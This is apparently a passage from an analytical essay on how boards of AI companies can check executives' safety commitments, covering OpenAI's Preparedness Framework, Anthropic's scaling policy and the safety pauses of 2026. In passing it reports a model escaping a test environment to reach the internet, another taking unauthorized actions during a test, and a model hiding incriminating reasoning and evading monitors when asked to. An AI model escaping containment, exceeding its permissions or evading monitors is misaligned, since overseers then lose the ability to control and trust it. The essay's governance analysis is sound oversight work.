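The board can improve on this with a ceiling *c*. The ceiling affects only models for which the executive would go higher, those with *t* between *c* − *b* and 1. The best ceiling equals the average *t* of these models, so *c* = (*c* − *b* + 1)/2, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*. The table shows the board's average loss as a share of its loss when it decides with no information.

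| Bias *b* | Board decides after cheap talk | Executive decides freely | Executive decides up to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.12 | 42% | 17% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 75% | 50% |

A board that delegates also has to commit to leaving permitted decisions alone, even when it can see that they are slightly too generous. If an executive with a bias of 0.05 chooses 0.55, the directors can infer that the model is at 0.50 and will want to cut the release back. If they do, the next executive will ask for more, and both sides will be back to cheap talk.

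None of this helps in the yes-or-no example, where the executive would release everything and the board would lose an average of 1 on each high-risk model. Delegation suits choices such as how many customers get early access, where executives also see a danger in going too far. Safety frameworks mix the two approaches by letting executives decide freely about weaker models and requiring them to meet conditions for stronger ones.

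### Promises that are expensive to break

Executives can also make their own promises more believable by attaching a price to them. This was the subject of the October 2023 paper that preceded the dispute over Toner's seat on OpenAI's board. Toner wrote *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price, whether political, reputational or monetary, if they back down. They distinguish four kinds:

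- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- *Sunk costs* are paid at the start, as when a company builds a testing facility.
- *Installment costs* continue into the future. OpenAI's expanded monitoring is an example, since the company estimates in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it adds roughly 20% to the computing it watches.
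- *Reducible costs* are paid up front but can shrink depending on what the sender does later, as with investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

A board can't tell whether a particular model is safe just from how much an executive spends. In the release example, an executive gains 1 from a release whether or not the model is safe, so even an executive with an unsafe model could afford a testing facility that cost 0.5. A bonus that the executive forfeits if the model proves unsafe is more informative, because an executive with a safe model risks nothing. Like a penalty for lying, the bonus has to be larger when an unsafe model is less likely to be exposed. Directors may still learn something about the executive's bias from the facility, since people who spend heavily on tests probably want to know the results.

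In their study of AI companies, Toner and her co-authors treated Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot Claude as a costly signal. Anthropic gave up a commercial lead by waiting, which a company that cared only about the market would probably not have done.

### What makes a commitment checkable

A broken promise costs nothing if nobody can tell that it was broken. Five features make a breach easier to see and harder to excuse:

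- **A named trigger.** A log can settle whether a model gained unapproved internet access. It can't settle whether "a serious concern" arose.
- **A dated filing.** If results are due 14 days before every release, a missing report is a fact that a director can raise without accusing anyone of hiding something.
- **A record outsiders can inspect.** Otherwise executives both keep the promise and certify that they kept it.
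- **A consequence that follows by default.** A release that stops until the committee approves it puts the burden on management. A release that goes ahead unless the committee objects puts it on part-time directors.
- **Someone else's consent to changes.** Executives who can amend a rule alone can amend it for the model in front of them.

The first year of OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general is a small test of how much precision matters. The memorandum required a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board within one year. Christiano was appointed to that role about six weeks before the deadline, and even the hostile *OpenAI Report Card* counts the requirement as met. The memorandum also requires the Foundation to staff and resource the Safety and Security Committee properly. Critics doubt that it has, and the argument could go on indefinitely because the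 requirement includes no number or date.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The triggers in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are fairly specific. A model reaches the "critical" level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many real, well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, pointed out that the company had not yet said what those safeguards would be.

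Staff compile one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards for the Safety Advisory Group, which advises Altman or a delegate. Whoever makes the decision also decides how much remaining risk to accept and appoints the group's members and chair. The decision-maker can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

The Safety and Security Committee is not part of this route. It gets "visibility into processes", may review decisions and can require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In the terms of Holmström's model, the board has delegated release decisions and kept the right to take them back. But the framework sets no deadline for either report to reach the committee, so a director who has received neither can't say that they are late. OpenAI could fix this by sending the committee both reports when the advisory group gets them, at least two weeks before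 a release.

One clause lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This helps directors more than it appears to, because an engineer who ran a test can compare the official summary with the result and has something definite to report if they don't match.

The framework's weakest point is that the managers it restrains can rewrite it. The advisory group reviews proposed amendments, but management decides on them. The April 2025 version was the first revision since December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Among other changes, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework and moved it to other policies.

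California's SB 53 adds some outside pressure, but it is uncertain how far the law applies to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match legal requirements, and described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond those requirements (OpenAI, 2026). A director shouldn't assume that the state would enforce every promise in the Preparedness Framework.

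### The attorney general's memorandum and Kolter's testimony

The committee had power over releases before the memorandum. In 2024, OpenAI made it an independent oversight body that could delay launches over safety concerns, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the October 2025 agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had.

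Before the memorandum, OpenAI could have taken back the power it gave the committee. The memorandum is an agreement with the attorney general, so OpenAI can't rewrite it alone. Stokel-Walker also notes that the committee can halt a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee is therefore not bound by the tests management has designed.

The memorandum names no event that would oblige the committee to act, and its broad rights to information mostly depend on someone asking. But the attorney general can take a charity to court. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the office has also announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

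Most of the evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter. In November 2025, Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Testifying in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had asked for more information many times.

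The two requests for delay show that the committee doesn't approve every release without objection. How much more they show depends on how many releases it considered. Suppose a well-informed committee would ask to delay one release in ten, a poorly informed one would ask to delay one in 50, and an observer initially gives each possibility a 50% chance. Two requests in 20 releases would raise the chance that the committee is well informed to 84%. Two in 60 would lower it to 15%.

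Even a correct count would be hard to interpret. Executives who expect a refusal may fix a model before the committee sees it, so a committee that rarely objects may still be doing its job. The requests for information may be the better sign, especially if any of them changed a decision.

### Anthropic's policy and its Trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to be the clearest example of a commitment tied to a specific condition. Under earlier versions, the company would not train or release models beyond certain capability levels until it had matching safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced much of this with risk reports every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it described as targets rather than hard commitments. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the world could end up less safe.

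The change means directors can no longer point to a threshold at which the company promised to stop. But regular reports are harder to skip unnoticed, and they come whether or not executives have a launch to promote. Anthropic still writes the reports, so management largely decides what they contain, except where outside reviewers check them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's framework. It is difficult to change because amendments need substantial agreement from several parties, according to Stokel-Walker. The trustees can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, but the arrangement does not specify what executives have to tell the board. The law scholar Kevin Frazier called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped to pick the first trustees.

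| | Trigger | Dated filing | Record outsiders can inspect | Consequence | Consent to changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability thresholds | None to the committee | Launch reports, which OpenAI may redact | More safeguards or a halt, as management judges | Management alone |
| OpenAI's memorandum | None for a halt | One year to add a director | The text, but not the committee's proceedings | The committee can halt a release | The attorney general |
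| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Weaker than before | Risk reports every three to six months | Published versions of the reports | Mostly damage to reputation | No outside body |
| Anthropic's Trust | None for releases | None for safety reports | Its powers, in the prospectus | Trustees can replace four directors | Several parties |

No row has all five features. OpenAI could combine its two documents by writing the framework's triggers and a reporting deadline into an agreement that can't be amended without the attorney general's consent. Anthropic could make a late or incomplete risk report a reason for the trustees to question the directors they elected.

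### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's framework faced its first real test after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. The company stopped some uses of its most advanced models in research. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model's successful attempts, on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer.

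Astra, a model that was not involved in the attack, then approached the critical threshold. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, rated Astra critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

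It is hard to say whether the rule worked. OpenAI acted on a suspicion rather than waiting for proof, accepted delays, and required stronger isolation and monitoring. But some Astra training continued under stricter controls, although the framework refers to halting development. The company also announced in the same document that the model had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough, so an outsider could not have determined that a halt was due and then checked that it happened. A committee could have done so if it had received the evaluations as they came in.

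It is not publicly known who decided on the August pause. In its accounts of August 18 and September 1, OpenAI wrote only "we" and mentioned neither the board nor the committee. Under the framework, Altman or a delegate would normally make the decision, but the committee could have asked for the pause or insisted on it. If management acted alone, the pause is evidence of the executives' willingness to slow down, but it does not show whether the board could have made them do so.

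The pause is some evidence that OpenAI cared about safety, because it delayed a valuable model and a company indifferent to safety would have had less reason to accept that delay. But OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure, so carrying on as normal would have harmed the company too.

According to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written digest of a story in *The Verge*, OpenAI began another pause on September 20, after a model broke out of a test environment and reached the internet. It stopped all training, evaluation and tool use on its top models. This pause was wider than the one in August and came less than three weeks after Astra's release. The September 1 assessment covered Astra's release, not every research environment, so the incident doesn't prove it wrong. But a director who had found the assessment reassuring would have had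 good reason to review it again.

Anthropic paused as well. Nolan (2026) reported in early September that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Less than a week before Nolan's report, Jackson and Ford had criticized Anthropic for not responding to OpenAI's pause. Anthropic may already have paused by then, but outsiders could not have known. Nobody can hold a company to a pause it reveals only afterwards, though the pause may still make its models safer.

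### When rules age and companies rewrite them

Detailed safety rules go out of date quickly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, and that OpenAI began rewriting it as models reached the thresholds it described. Tests go out of date even faster. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for attacks that use known flaws. OpenAI then built a new version from more recent flaws because it worried that the model had seen the old ones in training.

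This is a good argument against fixing the tests in a binding document, but a much weaker one against fixing the procedure, because a duty to give the committee the full results two weeks before a release doesn't depend on which benchmark is current. Where a standard is missing, the framework's instruction to halt until the company has written one is a sensible default, since it gives executives a reason to write it. But management also decides when the new standard is good enough.

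Executives don't always rewrite safety rules to escape them. OpenAI's changes of August 2026 mostly tightened its practices, and requiring outside consent for every change would have delayed them. A board could let executives tighten the rules immediately but require the committee's consent to loosen them, and apply any looser rule only to models whose tests haven't started. Executives would then gain nothing by changing the passing score for a model that had just failed.

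Competition is a more serious objection. Anthropic argued for revising its policy on the grounds that a promise to stop can help less careful rivals, and OpenAI's framework also accounts for this problem. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully. This is better than lowering requirements silently, but management again judges whether the conditions are met.

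Competition is a much stronger argument against promising to pause than against promising to report, because a company loses very little ground to competitors by telling its directors what its tests found. Executives who say they can't promise to pause should therefore still be able to promise to report, and a board should be suspicious if they refuse both.

### What the holder of a halt power hears

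A committee that can stop any release still has to know which ones to stop. If it learns in time about a share *r* of the unsafe routine models, its average gain is 0.5 + 0.4*r*. When *r* is zero, the power to stop releases adds nothing, however strong its legal wording.

Jackson and Ford report that, after the warnings of May and June, an outage on the message board the AI agents were using led OpenAI to open a security incident on July 5, six days before the Hugging Face attack. As with the earlier warnings, it is not publicly known whether the committee heard about the incident.

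Power over releases would not have been enough, because the attack happened during internal testing. The memorandum lets the committee require changes to safety procedures, so it could have ordered tighter test environments, but it would have needed a reason to look at them. Reporting duties tied only to launches don't cover dangers that arise earlier.

Since then, OpenAI has adopted a rule that comes close to what a board needs. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule has a trigger, a deadline and a default, but as OpenAI describes it, the alert goes only to staff. Sending the committee a copy, with a short account of what the teams decided, would take almost no effort, and directors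 would learn of trouble long before a release.

The committee would also have to know how far to trust the monitors. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, that the model was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to try, although it respected safety restrictions better overall. A month without alerts could mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitors missed something, so the committee would need regular results from tests in which someone deliberately tries to get past the monitors.
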